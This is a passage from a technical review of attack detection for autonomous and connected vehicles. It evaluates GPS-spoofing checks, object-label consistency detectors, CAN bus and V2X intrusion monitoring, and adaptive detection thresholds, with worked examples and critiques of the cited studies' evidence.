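After an alarm, the car is moving through traffic without a reliable estimate of its position. LD3 brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops the car in its own lane, because pulling over would require knowing where the roadside is. Shen and colleagues accept that stopping in the lane is not ideal, but they consider it much safer than leaving the lane, as long as following drivers keep their distance.

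A car travelling at 27 metres per second takes about 7 seconds and more than 90 metres to stop, and it has to keep steering while the spoofing continues. If it steered by the camera alone, anyone who can fool a lane detector could misdirect it, so LD3 combines both sources and gives less weight to whichever one pulls the car harder to the side.

It does this by adjusting the uncertainty values in a Kalman filter. Normally each source supplies its own value, which an attacker may be able to influence. LD3 calculates most of the comparison from behaviour instead, by adding up the size of each source's recent offsets from the lane centre. The uncertainty *R* of a source is then:

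*R* = *λ* √(its own total / the other source's total) + (1 − *λ*) *P*

Here *P* is the uncertainty that the source supplies and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. If the recent offsets add up to 4 metres for the fused position and 1 metre for the camera, the square roots are 2 and 1, and the filter gives the camera more weight. The attacker has to pull less hard to regain influence, which limits how far the car can move before it stops.

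On one motorway recording, the system detected every attack, but more than 75% still reached their goal when the car braked and kept steering by the false position. None reached their goal when the car used this weighting. Across all the recordings, the car crossed a lane line in 4 of 562 attacks, and each time it returned to its lane before stopping.

Chen and colleagues designed their system to keep the car driving. It disconnects the satellite receiver and estimates the car's position from inertial sensors, the lane camera and the map. This avoids stopping the car in a live lane, but the car then depends on the camera for longer.

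### The evidence for LD3

The 562 attacks took place on four recordings from the KAIST urban driving dataset, two on local roads and two on motorways. Some recordings had snow on the road and others a low sun. LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms. These results are weaker evidence than 562 separate drives would give, because the team started the attack at successive moments along the same four drives. They also chose the detector's settings on these recordings. The two offsets never differed by as much as 0.6 metres in normal driving, so setting the drift parameter to 0.6 made a false alarm impossible on these drives.

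Shen and colleagues do not give the total length of the four recordings, but they report that a separate night drive covered about 25 kilometres of local roads and motorways. On that drive, LD3 detected all 98 simulated attacks, again without a false alarm. At the usual 95% confidence level, no false alarms in 25 kilometres is still compatible with a rate of one every 8 kilometres. A robotaxi that stopped in its lane that often would be unusable, so the night drive cannot show that LD3 is ready for service.

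The recordings probably also make detection look earlier than it would be in practice. On average, LD3 raised the alarm before the offset reached half a metre. But a recorded car cannot react to a false position, so the team assumed it would drift the same distance in the opposite direction, and both shifts appear to count towards the residual. In one example, an offset of 0.36 metres triggered an alarm, about half the offset that the settings suggest would be needed. On a moving car, steering keeps bringing the estimated position back towards the lane centre, so most of the residual would have to come from the car's real drift.

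Simulation avoids this problem because the car does react. In ten attacked runs in each of four road settings, LD3 detected every attack and always stopped the car in its lane. The car's largest offset averaged 0.43 to 0.69 metres, depending on the road. Without LD3, the car fell off the road or hit a tree, barrier or lane divider.

Shen and colleagues ran SAVIOR, the physics-based detector from 2020, on the same recordings, and it did little better than random guessing. On a winding local road, where an attack needs to move the car only 1.3 metres, the bicycle model's predicted position was off by more than a metre within one second. The recordings lacked the steering and throttle commands, so the team reconstructed them, but a second dataset that included the real commands gave a similar result. Tuning by a rival team may again explain part of the gap, but probably not a drop to near chance.

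The physical test used a full-size drivable chassis in a car park, on a marked lane 3.5 metres wide. At 4 metres per second, LD3 kept the chassis within 0.36 metres of the lane centre on average and stopped it within 0.1 metres. Without LD3, the chassis drifted more than 2 metres, and the team had to stop it by remote control. However, the team inserted the false positions in software and calculated the lane offset from the map and the true position, because Autoware's lane detector could not supply it in metres. The test is therefore good evidence that the steering and braking work at low speed, but it did not test lane detection by camera.

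### LD3 against informed attackers

Shen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows LD3's settings and keeps the residual just below the alarm threshold. If the lane camera made no errors, this attacker could move the car 0.7 metres, roughly to the lane line. A better-informed attacker could wait for a camera error in the attacker's favour. In the worst recording, this attacker could move the car 0.99 metres with an average camera error and 1.29 metres with a rare large one.

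The team concludes that LD3 keeps such attacks below their goal, since an undetected drift of 1.29 metres is one centimetre short of the 1.3 metres needed to leave a local road. However, the 1.29 figure comes from a motorway recording, where the goal was 1.9 metres. On either road, a car 1.29 metres off centre is well into the next lane. The attack would also require exact and instant control of the fused position, which FusionRipper lacks. LD3 therefore limits undetected drift, but not tightly enough to keep the car in its lane on a narrow street.

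Shen and colleagues also tested errors in the lane camera during LD3's stopping phase. The errors came from a patch, designed in earlier research, that looks like dirt and bends the lane lines a camera detects. The car strayed by only 0.08 metres on average because the weighting favoured the uncorrupted position. But the patch can affect the steering only after it sets off the alarm, so an attacker who wanted only to halt traffic would already have succeeded.

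### Whether an object behaves like its label

The same reasoning applies to the objects a car detects. A fake pedestrian must both look and move like a real one. A real object also blocks the laser, leaving an empty shadow in the LiDAR's point cloud.

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, a detector that checks whether an object's movement matches its label. Camera software labels each object, draws a box around it in every frame, and links the boxes into a track. A pedestrian's box is tall and narrow and usually near the edge of the image, while the box around a car ahead is wider and stays near the middle. PercepGuard gives only the track to a neural network, which predicts the type of object. If the prediction differs from the label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Five frames are enough for this check, which is 0.17 seconds of video at 30 frames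 a second.

On recorded drives, PercepGuard raised a false alarm for 5% of objects. At that rate, a car tracking twenty objects would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Such an alarm could justify checking the object more closely, but hardly an emergency stop.

PercepGuard detected nearly every attacker who did not know about it. Attackers who did know designed an image patch to change the shape of the object's box as well as its label, and with the largest patch, detection fell to 86%. A simulated projector that could alter most of the scene reduced detection to 42%. Man and colleagues then gave the network two more signals, the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. If the car is traveling at 40 miles an hour and a supposed pedestrian stays directly in front of it, the pedestrian is almost certainly another vehicle. In simulation,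 these signals restored detection to 99%. The team then let the attacker falsify them too.

| Sensors the informed attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 72.7% |

Losing the LiDAR matters little because the growth of an object's box in the camera image already shows how quickly the object is getting nearer. The car's own speed is harder to infer from the boxes, so losing it does much more harm. A sensor's value depends on how much it measures that the others do not. The speed reading is also vulnerable because it often travels over the CAN bus. Man and colleagues do not consider attackers who have access to the bus.

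Researchers testing PercepGuard also drove behind a truck with a large monitor on its tailgate, or projected images onto it. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a person.

PercepGuard's main limit is that it protects little besides an object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that leaves labels unchanged but shifts the bounding boxes slightly, so that the car misjudges where another vehicle is going. The paper reports that PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. In tests on drones that follow a target, an attack designed to evade PercepGuard lowered its detection rate to 2.8%, according to *FlyTrap* (2025).

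Other designs check more than one object's label. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) looks for false sensor data by testing in real time whether the data are consistent in space and over time. PhySense (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) represents the objects in a scene and their relations over time as a graph, and checks the whole graph at once. This takes more computing than checking one track, so PhySense splits the work into parallel steps to keep up with the car's control cycle. The team tested it on datasets and in real driving.

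A language model can make some of these judgements from general knowledge about roads. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives examples in which a model received seven successive frames of driving data. In one, a stop sign became a speed limit sign in the fourth frame. In another, the car ahead jumped into the next lane, and in a third, the car's label changed to a stop sign. The model identified the inconsistency each time. These three staged scenes illustrate the method, but they cannot establish how often the model would miss an attack or wrongly flag a real but unusual scene.

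### Where independence fails

A system that combines a camera with LiDAR can still miss a false distance, because cameras measure direction well but distance poorly. If a car is 40 metres ahead and a laser adds false LiDAR points 30 metres ahead in the same direction, both sets of points fall on the same part of the camera image, so the camera cannot easily contradict the false distance. Miroslav Pajic of Duke University told the trade magazine Power Systems Design that a few false points in front of or behind a real object can lead such systems to make dangerous decisions.

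*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a LiDAR attack based on this geometry that succeeded against all eight perception algorithms tested, including ones that combined LiDAR with a camera. Radar would be a better check than a second camera because it measures distance directly. The survey also covers objects shaped to deceive several sensors at once. One 3D-printed object fooled both camera and LiDAR, and a later one targeted camera, LiDAR and radar. These attacks need no synchronised equipment because every sensor correctly measures the same misleading shape.

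Checks for consistency over time have a similar weakness. The attack in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses a fixed pattern that looks different as a car's viewing angle changes. The perception software places the object in a slightly different wrong position in each frame, and the errors add up to smooth, believable motion that makes the car brake unnecessarily. The tests used public datasets and a limited set of driving systems, so the effect on a commercial car is uncertain.

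An attacker can also forge data for two sensors separately and make the results match. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports an 85.5% success rate across 400 recorded scenes for false objects placed at the same position in camera and LiDAR data. The attack targeted PointPillars, which in its standard form detects objects using only LiDAR. The rate is therefore better evidence that the false LiDAR points resembled an object than that the forged camera and LiDAR data would pass a strict comparison.

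LD3 has the same exposure, and Shen and colleagues did not test simultaneous attacks on the position and the lane camera. They argue that such an attack is very difficult today because the known lane attacks need a pattern on the road, and an attacker cannot place one in advance without knowing where the filter will fail. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) weakens this argument with its finding that satellite spoofing works faster when a car is accelerating from a standstill or cruising at high speed. Cars often pull away from a standstill at junctions, where lane markings also tend to be missing. The 0.8% figure describes attacks that were not timed this way, and it could be higher for attacks that are.

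Bad weather can remove this independence even without an attacker. Fog and heavy snow degrade the camera and the LiDAR together, and snow can also cover the lane markings. When the camera finds neither lane line, LD3 reuses the last offset, which is reasonable for a moment but not for a long stretch of covered road. LD3 did work on the recordings with snow on the road, so it can tolerate some snow.

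Lane markings also show only how far left or right the car is within a lane. If the car's estimated position is ten metres too far along a straight road, the lines will still appear where the car expects them. The markings don't show which lane the car is in either. *SLAMSpoof* reports that false laser returns can shift a LiDAR-based position by 4.2 metres or more, which is wider than a typical lane. LD3 would probably catch such an error while it was growing, but if the estimated position jumped by exactly one lane width, the two offsets would agree again.

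Shen and colleagues suggest that stop lines and crossings could fill part of this gap, but they are unsure how common such markings are and how reliably software can recognise them. Wang, Hong and Ban (2022), in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, propose roadside radio units that broadcast location information, so that a passing car can calculate its position without satellites. Such a unit could work at a junction with no road markings. Between units, the car would have to predict its position from the last broadcast and a model of its own motion. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the broadcasts.

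## The case for monitoring the in-vehicle network and outside messages

Network monitoring can catch an attack before it affects the car's motion, because a forged command to turn the wheels must first travel over the car's wiring as a message, and a false warning about traffic ahead must arrive by radio. The motion monitors described earlier took between 0.1 and 10 seconds to detect an attack because the car first had to move wrongly. A full CAN message takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at a typical speed of 500,000 bits per second, and a monitor that judges the message within that time can stop it from having any effect.

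Network traffic is also more regular than road traffic. *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016) examines logs from two ordinary vehicles. A 2010 Toyota Camry sent 42 kinds of message, 39 of them at fixed intervals of between 10 milliseconds and 5 seconds. A 2010 Dodge Ram pickup sent 55 kinds, all at fixed intervals.

### How control units share the CAN bus

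Every control unit on the bus receives every message. Messages carry no sender or receiver address. Each message begins with an identifier that shows what it contains and how urgent it is, followed by up to 8 bytes of data.

The identifier also determines which unit goes first when two start transmitting together. Each unit sends its identifier bit by bit, and a 0 on the bus overrides a 1. A unit that sends a 1 but reads back a 0 stops and tries again later. For example, the identifiers 0B0 and 1A0, written here in base 16, are 00010110000 and 00110100000 in binary. The first two bits match, but at the third, the unit sending 1A0 sends a 1, reads back a 0 and stops. The message with the lower identifier always goes first, so an attacker who floods the bus with low identifiers can keep other messages waiting.

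This procedure does not verify who sent a message. Normally only one unit uses a given identifier, but any unit can transmit it. Cho and Shin distinguish three attacks that follow from this: injecting false messages among the genuine ones, silencing a unit, and a *masquerade*, in which the attacker silences one unit and sends its messages from another on the original schedule. The researchers who remotely controlled a Jeep Cherokee needed a masquerade to work its brakes, because the collision-prevention system they were using switched off when false messages arrived alongside genuine ones.

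### What four kinds of detector find in one log

The invented log below shows three separate attacks on a car travelling at a steady 20 metres per second on a level road. Identifier 0B0 carries the wheel speed every 10 milliseconds, and 1A0 carries the braking request every 20. The log omits most messages, and its last column is an added explanation that the bus does not carry.

| Time (ms) | Identifier | Content | Actual sender |
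|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0B0 | Speed 20.00 m/s | Wheel-speed unit |
| 2 | 1A0 | Brake request 0% | Driving computer |
| 10 | 0B0 | Speed 20.00 m/s | Wheel-speed unit |
| 13 | 0B0 | Speed 0.00 m/s | Entertainment unit (injection) |
| 20 | 0B0 | Speed 20.00 m/s | Wheel-speed unit |
| 1,000 | 0B0 | Speed 19.95 m/s | Entertainment unit (masquerade) |
| 1,002 | 1A0 | Brake request 0% | Driving computer |
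| 1,010 | 0B0 | Speed 19.90 m/s | Entertainment unit (masquerade) |
| 1,020 | 0B0 | Speed 19.85 m/s | Entertainment unit (masquerade) |
| 2,002 | 1A0 | Brake request 60% | Driving computer (altered software) |
| 2,100 | 0B0 | Speed 19.60 m/s | Wheel-speed unit |

**Timing rules** catch the speed reading at 13 milliseconds because it arrives 7 milliseconds early. They would also detect a unit that stops sending messages, but they miss the masquerade and the false brake request because the messages in both arrive on schedule.

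Cho and Shin use **clock fingerprints** to detect masquerade attacks. Each control unit times its messages with a quartz crystal, and no two crystals run at exactly the same speed. CAN does not synchronise the units' clocks, so one can drift by as much as 2.4 seconds in a day. The detector records the arrival times of 20 messages, calculates their average deviation from an even schedule, and adds that figure to a running total. Plotted against time, the total forms a straight line whose slope shows how fast the sender's clock runs relative to the monitor's. If another unit takes over the identifier, the slope changes, and a CUSUM detector raises the alarm as the totals move away from the old line.

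On a 2013 Honda Accord, the clocks of four control units drifted by 78, 96, 200 and 266 microseconds per second. In the Camry, the drift rates of two units differed by only 3%, too little to tell them apart reliably. For such cases, Cho and Shin compare small moment-to-moment fluctuations in timing. In the Camry, these fluctuations had a correlation of 0.99 for two messages from the same unit and 0.03 for messages from the two similar units.

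The team built four sets of 300 attacks from 30 minutes of Honda traffic. The slope alone detected every perfectly timed masquerade, the hardest type, with a false-alarm rate of 0.055%. Comparing fluctuations as well removed the false alarms. But half an hour of data from one car covers little of the heat, cold and ageing that affect a crystal. In the live test on the Honda, the team also imitated the masquerade by recording one unit's messages under another's identifier, so no attacker had to take over a schedule in real time.

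This method would detect the masquerade in the invented log, but not from the three messages shown, because each update needs 20 messages, or 0.2 seconds of wheel-speed readings. An attacker may also imitate the victim's clock in software, a "cloaking" attack described in the survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025). The method can detect messages injected at irregular times but cannot trace them to a sender. *Viden* (2017) traces them by the voltage each unit puts on the wires, which does not depend on timing.

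Voltage monitors are also vulnerable because voltages change with the environment. A monitor has to keep updating its profiles, and an attacker can use the updates to corrupt the profiles gradually, as Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road*, a review of 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences.

**Content checks** test whether the data make sense. The injected reading fails at once because no car can slow from 20 metres per second to zero in 3 milliseconds. The masquerade is harder to catch because each reading is in range and close to the one before. But the readings fall by 0.05 metres per second every 10 milliseconds, which means firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, while the brake request stays at zero. A rule that compares the two identifiers would catch this contradiction, but only if an engineer had thought to write it.

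**Learned sequence models** find such relations in recorded traffic. One common design, an autoencoder, compresses a sequence of messages into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training only on normal traffic, it reconstructs normal sequences more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large error signals a possible attack. Such a model could flag the falling speed without a hand-written rule, but engineers would find the alarm harder to explain.

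*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) summarises a 2025 survey by Asaouer and Boubiche of newer generative models for detecting attacks on in-vehicle networks, including transformers and diffusion models. The survey found that these models can adapt to attacks missing from their training data, but none of the systems it covered responded to the attacks they detected. How well their detection scores on recorded attacks carry over to a road car depends on how realistic those attacks are.

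*Stateful Behavior Inference and Runtime Enforcement for Vehicle Network Security* (2025) presents a method that engineers can inspect more easily. For each driving situation, the method infers a state machine, which is a map of permitted states and the steps between them. It enforces that map while the car is running and uses fingerprints to authenticate messages. The tests used a Toyota Prius and a driving simulator.

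All four kinds of detector would probably miss the false brake request at 2,002 milliseconds, because it comes from the right unit at the right time and the wheel speed then falls as it should. Serag and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a compromised brake unit sends false values under its own identifier. Detecting it requires modeling how those values relate to the rest of the vehicle, which they consider a difficult and unsolved problem.

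### Stopping a message on the wire

A CAN monitor can block a message while it is still being sent. If the monitor overwrites a 1 with a 0, the receivers' hardware registers an error and discards the message before any software reads it. *ERACAN* (Tang, Serag and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that can optionally block messages this way. On a test bench and a real vehicle's bus, it detected every attack by conventional attackers and more than 99.7% of attacks by stronger attackers, who can also manipulate individual bits.

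When blocking is switched on, a false alarm deletes a genuine message. Losing one wheel-speed reading matters little because the next arrives 10 milliseconds later. Cutting off the sender is riskier. Serag and colleagues argue that it would make no sense, for example, to shut down a compromised brake unit because it is disturbing the entertainment system.

Blocking single messages also does little against an attacker who occupies the whole bus. Of the 107 defence papers in the review, only 5 deal mainly with keeping the bus available, and 88 deal with false or altered messages. Defences against a stronger attacker, such as relays that disconnect sections of the wiring, need expensive new hardware and may also cut off healthy units.

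### Seven flaws in CAN XL

Replacing the bus will not remove these problems. CAN XL, the newest version of the standard, carries up to 2,048 bytes of data per message (Lennartsson, 2026, *11 reasons to use CAN XL*). This suits the large amounts of data that driver-assistance systems exchange.

In September 2026, Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reported seven previously unknown flaws in a newer in-vehicle network. An attacker who already controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, take a chosen computer offline, send different information to different systems, or disrupt all communication. The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test network. Several attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on the older bus. The network's core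 rules for sending messages and handling errors also kept every known weakness of earlier versions.

The flaws do not give anyone a way into the car, few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, and one manufacturer has released a fix for its device. But the flaws are in the standard, so every device that follows it inherits them. In *11 reason to use CAN XL* (2026), an earlier version of the same list, Lennartsson counts easy detection of frames that break the rules as an advantage, but this helps less when the weakness is in the rules themselves. The Georgia Tech team proposed changes to the standard that would prevent several of the attacks, and recommended both message authentication and software that detects unusual activity.

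### Why a signed warning can still be false

V2X messages, unlike those on the CAN bus, carry proof of their sender. An equipped car broadcasts its position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second. It signs each message with a short-lived digital certificate. Receivers check the signature before using the content, and an outsider without a certificate cannot produce a valid one.

The signature on a message proves only that an enrolled device sent it and that nobody has altered it since. Boddupalli and Ray point out in *REDEM* that an attacker can buy a car and tamper with its radio equipment. An honest owner's car can also sign a false position if someone is spoofing its satellite receiver.

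Misbehaviour detection therefore checks the message's content. Suppose a message reports that a car 60 metres ahead in the same lane is travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The next message, a tenth of a second later, should place it about 2.5 metres further on and 0.6 metres per second slower. The car should also have a history of earlier positions, because a vehicle cannot suddenly appear in the middle of a lane. The receiving car's radar and cameras should also detect something 60 metres ahead.

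Comparing a message with data from the car's own sensors is the strongest of these tests, but it is not always possible. If a lorry blocks the view, the car cannot use its sensors to check the message, yet radio warnings are most useful when a hazard is hidden. In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker can also pose as dozens of cars and make each one move believably. Medam argues that a single vehicle cannot reliably detect this and needs observations from other vehicles.

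### RACCON: correcting the response

A car that cannot tell whether a message is true may still be able to limit the message's effect. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Boddupalli, Rao and Ray, 2022) presents RACCON, a system that does this for one use of V2X, following the car ahead.

Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. The cooperative version also receives the leading car's intended acceleration by radio, which lets it follow more closely. In the version that Boddupalli and colleagues used, the following car's acceleration is:

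*a* = 0.66 *a*ₚ + 0.99 (*v*ₚ − *v*) + 4.08 (*g* − 0.55 *v* − 1)

Here *a*ₚ is the acceleration that the leading car reports, *v*ₚ is its speed, *v* is the following car's speed and *g* is the gap in metres. The controller's target gap is 0.55 seconds of travel plus one metre, or 17.5 metres at 30 metres per second. Ordinary cruise control assumes the leading car is braking as hard as it can, and its target is 1.2 seconds of travel plus one metre, or 37 metres at the same speed. Only *a*ₚ arrives by radio. If it is 1 metre per second squared too high, the following car's acceleration is initially 0.66 metres per second squared too high, and the short gap leaves little room for error.

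RACCON checks the controller's response with a small neural network, trained on normal driving, that predicts the acceleration the controller should produce. If the prediction and the actual output differ by more than a threshold, RACCON discards the leading car's acceleration received by radio and calculates it from changes in that car's measured speed instead. It recalculates the response with this value, and a second network calculates another response from the car's own sensors alone. RACCON then selects a response that would keep the headway safe even if the leading car suddenly stopped. If neither qualifies, the car falls back on ordinary cruise control.

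The team tested RACCON on a driving simulator in 24 combinations of road, weather and time of day. When false messages were meant to bring the cars dangerously close, RACCON kept the headway between 0.55 and 0.75 seconds. Without a defence, the headway fell below 0.55 seconds, and some runs ended in a collision. Switching to ordinary cruise control prevented collisions but left the headway above 0.75 seconds for more than 40% of the attack. When the messages were meant to open wasteful gaps, the headway peaked at about 0.65 seconds with RACCON, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence.

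The detection behind these results was much weaker. In one test, the attack falsified about a quarter of the messages. At thresholds low enough to catch nearly all of the falsified messages, only 25 to 35% of the alarms were correct, compared with about 25% if every message had set off an alarm.

Part of the reason may be that the network receives the same inputs as the controller, including the false acceleration. A network that imitated the controller perfectly would always match its output and never raise an alarm. Detection depends on false messages producing combinations of inputs that were absent from the network's training data.

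RACCON can tolerate so many false alarms because each one only makes the car continue with a slightly different estimate, whereas a false alarm in LD3, the lane-checking system, stops the car in traffic. The drawback is that RACCON relies heavily on the car's own sensors, which Boddupalli and colleagues assume nobody has attacked. Calculating acceleration from successive speed readings also magnifies measurement noise, so the ride could be rougher with real radar in rain than it was in the simulator.

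### Three tiers and the danger of dropping a real warning

Medam's proposal, from August 2026, covers V2X messages of every kind. It starts from the 100 milliseconds between one routine safety message and the next. Within the first 10 milliseconds, software in the car assigns each message to one of four actions:

- *Accept*: pass the message to the driving software.
- *Drop*: discard it, but only for a definite failure such as an invalid certificate or an expired timestamp.
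- *Quarantine*: hold an anomalous message for review and use a safe default in the meantime.
- *Escalate*: send a message that the software cannot classify in time to a roadside computer.

The roadside computer has 10 to 50 milliseconds to compare the message with what other vehicles nearby have observed. Both steps together should take less than 60 milliseconds. A third tier, in the cloud, improves the detection models over minutes or hours. It is not used for decisions about individual messages, because a round trip to the cloud can take 50 to 200 milliseconds.

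The design favours escalating messages over dropping them. Medam argues that a system that discards a genuine emergency warning to keep out a forged one only replaces one failure with another. A car at 30 metres per second travels less than 2 metres in 60 milliseconds, so a short wait does far less harm than a lost warning.

The roadside tier then reintroduces the risk of losing a genuine warning. If a suspicious message reports an urgent hazard, the roadside computer accepts it when at least one other vehicle has observed the hazard and otherwise drops it. But the first car to reach a hazard is often the only one that has seen it. Suppose a car rounds a bend at night, brakes for a fallen tree and sends a warning with a slightly wrong position. The only other car is 150 metres behind and cannot see the tree, so it cannot confirm the warning and the system discards it.

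Without a roadside computer, the car quarantines doubtful messages instead, and the outcome depends on a "safe default" that Medam does not define. The car could, for example, slow gently on an unconfirmed warning and brake hard only when its own sensors agree. This would still give it some extra time to respond to a genuine warning, but an attacker could use false warnings to slow traffic.

Medam presents the design as an architecture and did not test it, even in simulation, so the time limits are targets. The closest earlier system that Medam cites took 18 milliseconds to respond, nearly twice the limit for the software in the car.

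### Should prevention come first?

The rival view is that a car should refuse messages from senders that haven't proven their identity, so that it has fewer messages to judge. A cryptographic check either passes or fails, with no threshold to tune and very few false alarms. Encryption stops an intruder from reading the traffic to learn its patterns. Separating the networks is even simpler. If a gateway between the entertainment unit and the driving systems blocked messages with identifier 0B0, the first two attacks in the log could not happen.

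Considerable evidence supports this view. Serag and colleagues conclude that CAN is easier to secure than commonly thought, with effective defences against 7 of the 10 types of attack on message integrity. Researchers also continue to improve authentication. *Caiba* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove a CAN message's source to many receivers at once. *CARBUROS*, a protocol for V2X, ties a vehicle's credentials to its presence at a particular place and time.

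Authentication takes up scarce space on the classic CAN bus, where a message holds 64 bits of data. AUTOSAR, an industry software standard, suggests using 24 bits for authentication, which leaves 40 for the message's content. A random guess at a 24-bit code succeeds about once in 17 million attempts, but a message with more than 40 bits of content must be split in two or use weaker authentication. Small control units may also struggle to check every message in time.

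Longer messages ease the shortage of space but don't solve the harder problem of how units share keys. If all the units in a group share one key, any compromised member can impersonate the others. Separate keys for each pair of units would prevent this, but a unit would then have to send the same reading several times. Serag and colleagues formally analysed two security extensions for newer networks, MACsec (for automotive Ethernet) and CANsec (for CAN XL, and still in development). Both protect against outsiders but not against a compromised unit that holds the group's key.

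Better key management would stop one unit from impersonating another, but it would not stop a unit from sending false data under its own identity. To separate the two problems, Serag and colleagues imagined an ideal bus on which only the authorised unit can send each message and nobody can block it. False data from a compromised unit still got through, because the fault is in the unit, not the network. The same applies to a healthy unit that passes on a spoofed sensor reading.

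Prevention should therefore come first against outsiders, where it is cheaper and more certain than any detector. It also leaves the monitor fewer attacks to detect, mostly from units authorized to send messages. Timing rules and sender fingerprints add little against these attacks, so the monitor has to compare the content of messages with the car's motion and surroundings. For example, the altered driving computer in the log would sign its brake request correctly, and only a camera or radar showing an empty road would contradict it.

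## The case for adjusting detection to the danger at hand

Most of the detectors described so far use one sensitivity threshold for the whole journey. An engineer sets it at a level passengers can tolerate, and it stays the same whether the car is on an empty motorway or a few metres behind a lorry. Akowuah and Kong argued that this is a mistake in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). In their view, no detector can minimise both delay and false alarms, so a car should favour faster detection when it is close to danger and fewer false alarms when it is far away.

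Their example is a cruise control system whose spoofed speed sensor reads too low. The car accelerates to compensate and closes on the vehicle in front. The detector has some time to confirm the attack if that vehicle is 200 metres away, but much less if it is 50 metres away, and an alarm after the crash is no more useful than a missed attack. Minimizing delay alone would not work, though, because a detector that raised an alarm at every reading would have the shortest possible delay but too many false alarms to be usable.

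The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, between false alarms and the harm an attacker can do. *OT-DETECT* (2026) derives a version of it for CUSUM. If *h* is the alarm threshold, the chance of missing an attack stays below *δ* once the detector has had this many readings:

(*θh* + log(1/*δ*)) / *c*

The constants *θ* and *c* depend on how the attack changes the detector's score. A higher threshold controls false alarms better but requires more readings. If *c* is small, the detector takes a long time to satisfy both requirements.

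Designers can speed up detection and reduce false alarms at once by switching to a better detector. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) simulated 1,000 randomly generated systems and found fewer false alarms with its own state estimator than with a Kalman filter. In many cases, lowering the threshold by a quarter from the level that rules out false alarms did not significantly increase them. A somewhat lower threshold may therefore speed up detection with almost no increase in false alarms, and a car could use it all the time.

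### How the drift parameter changes the delay

Akowuah and Kong keep the threshold fixed and adjust the drift parameter *b*, which CUSUM subtracts from each residual before adding it to the running sum. In their version, the sum also resets to zero after an alarm. If the residual holds steady at a value *r* above *b*, the sum grows by *r* − *b* with each reading, and the alarm comes at the first reading *n* for which *n*(*r* − *b*) exceeds the threshold.

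Suppose a sensor reports 20 times a second, the residual is constantly 1 and the threshold is 4. With a drift of 0.2, the sum grows by 0.8 per reading, so it reaches 4 at the fifth reading and passes it at the sixth, after 0.3 seconds. With a drift of 0.8, the sum grows by only 0.2 per reading and passes 4 at the 21st, after 1.05 seconds. A residual that stays below the drift never raises an alarm, and an attacker who knows the drift setting could exploit this.

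In return, the larger drift tolerates more ordinary error. If a rough stretch of road held the residual at 0.5 for a second, a drift of 0.2 would give a false alarm at the 14th reading, while a drift of 0.8 would give none. The choice hardly matters for a very large residual, such as 5, which triggers the alarm on the first reading with either setting.

### From the car's situation to a deadline

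To choose the drift, the car first needs a detection deadline. Akowuah and Kong approximate it by the earliest time at which the car could enter an unsafe state. Their method needs no equations of motion. From recorded driving, the designer finds the fastest rise and the fastest fall of each sensor's reading, in units per second. The fall is a negative number. On the road, the method assumes that the present reading *y* will change at one of these extreme rates, so that after *T* seconds it could be as high or as low as:

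- *y* + fastest rise × *T*
- *y* + fastest fall × *T*

The sensor's deadline is the first *T* at which either value enters a range the designer has marked as unsafe. For example, if a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, speeds of 30 metres per second and above count as unsafe, and the fastest recorded rise is 2.5 metres per second each second, the speed sensor's deadline is 2 seconds. The car's deadline is the shortest among its sensors.

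The formula printed in the paper instead multiplies the present reading by (1 + rate × time), which would give a deadline of 0.08 seconds in this example. Since the paper defines the rate as the change in the reading per second, the formula should add the change to the present reading, as above.

If the recorded trips include no emergency stop, the estimated maximum deceleration will be too low and some deadlines will be too long. Measurement noise has the opposite effect, because an error of 0.1 metres per second between two readings 0.05 seconds apart looks like an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

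The second step uses a lookup table. Before the car goes into service, the designer runs simulated attacks at each drift setting and records the detection delay. While driving, the car looks up a drift whose delay fits the current deadline, which takes almost no computing.

### Six simulated attacks on real driving data

Akowuah and Kong tested the design on about 2.5 hours of public recordings from one passenger car, with 20 readings a second. A neural network learned to predict each reading from related sensors. For instance, wheel speed tends to rise and fall with engine speed and boost pressure, so a false wheel speed is inconsistent with both. The recordings contained no attacks, so the researchers altered the data to imitate six kinds of attack, each lasting 10 seconds. The table gives the detection delay in seconds for three of the seven drift settings they listed.

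| Change to the readings | Drift 0.2 | Drift 0.5 | Drift 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount added | 0.30 | 0.53 | 1.40 |
| Replaced by a fixed value | 1.31 | 1.98 | 3.13 |
| Gradual shift towards a target | 1.57 | 2.09 | 2.56 |
| True and false values alternating | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.54 |
| Delayed by 10 seconds | 2.21 | 2.48 | 2.76 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.42 | 2.24 | 4.63 |

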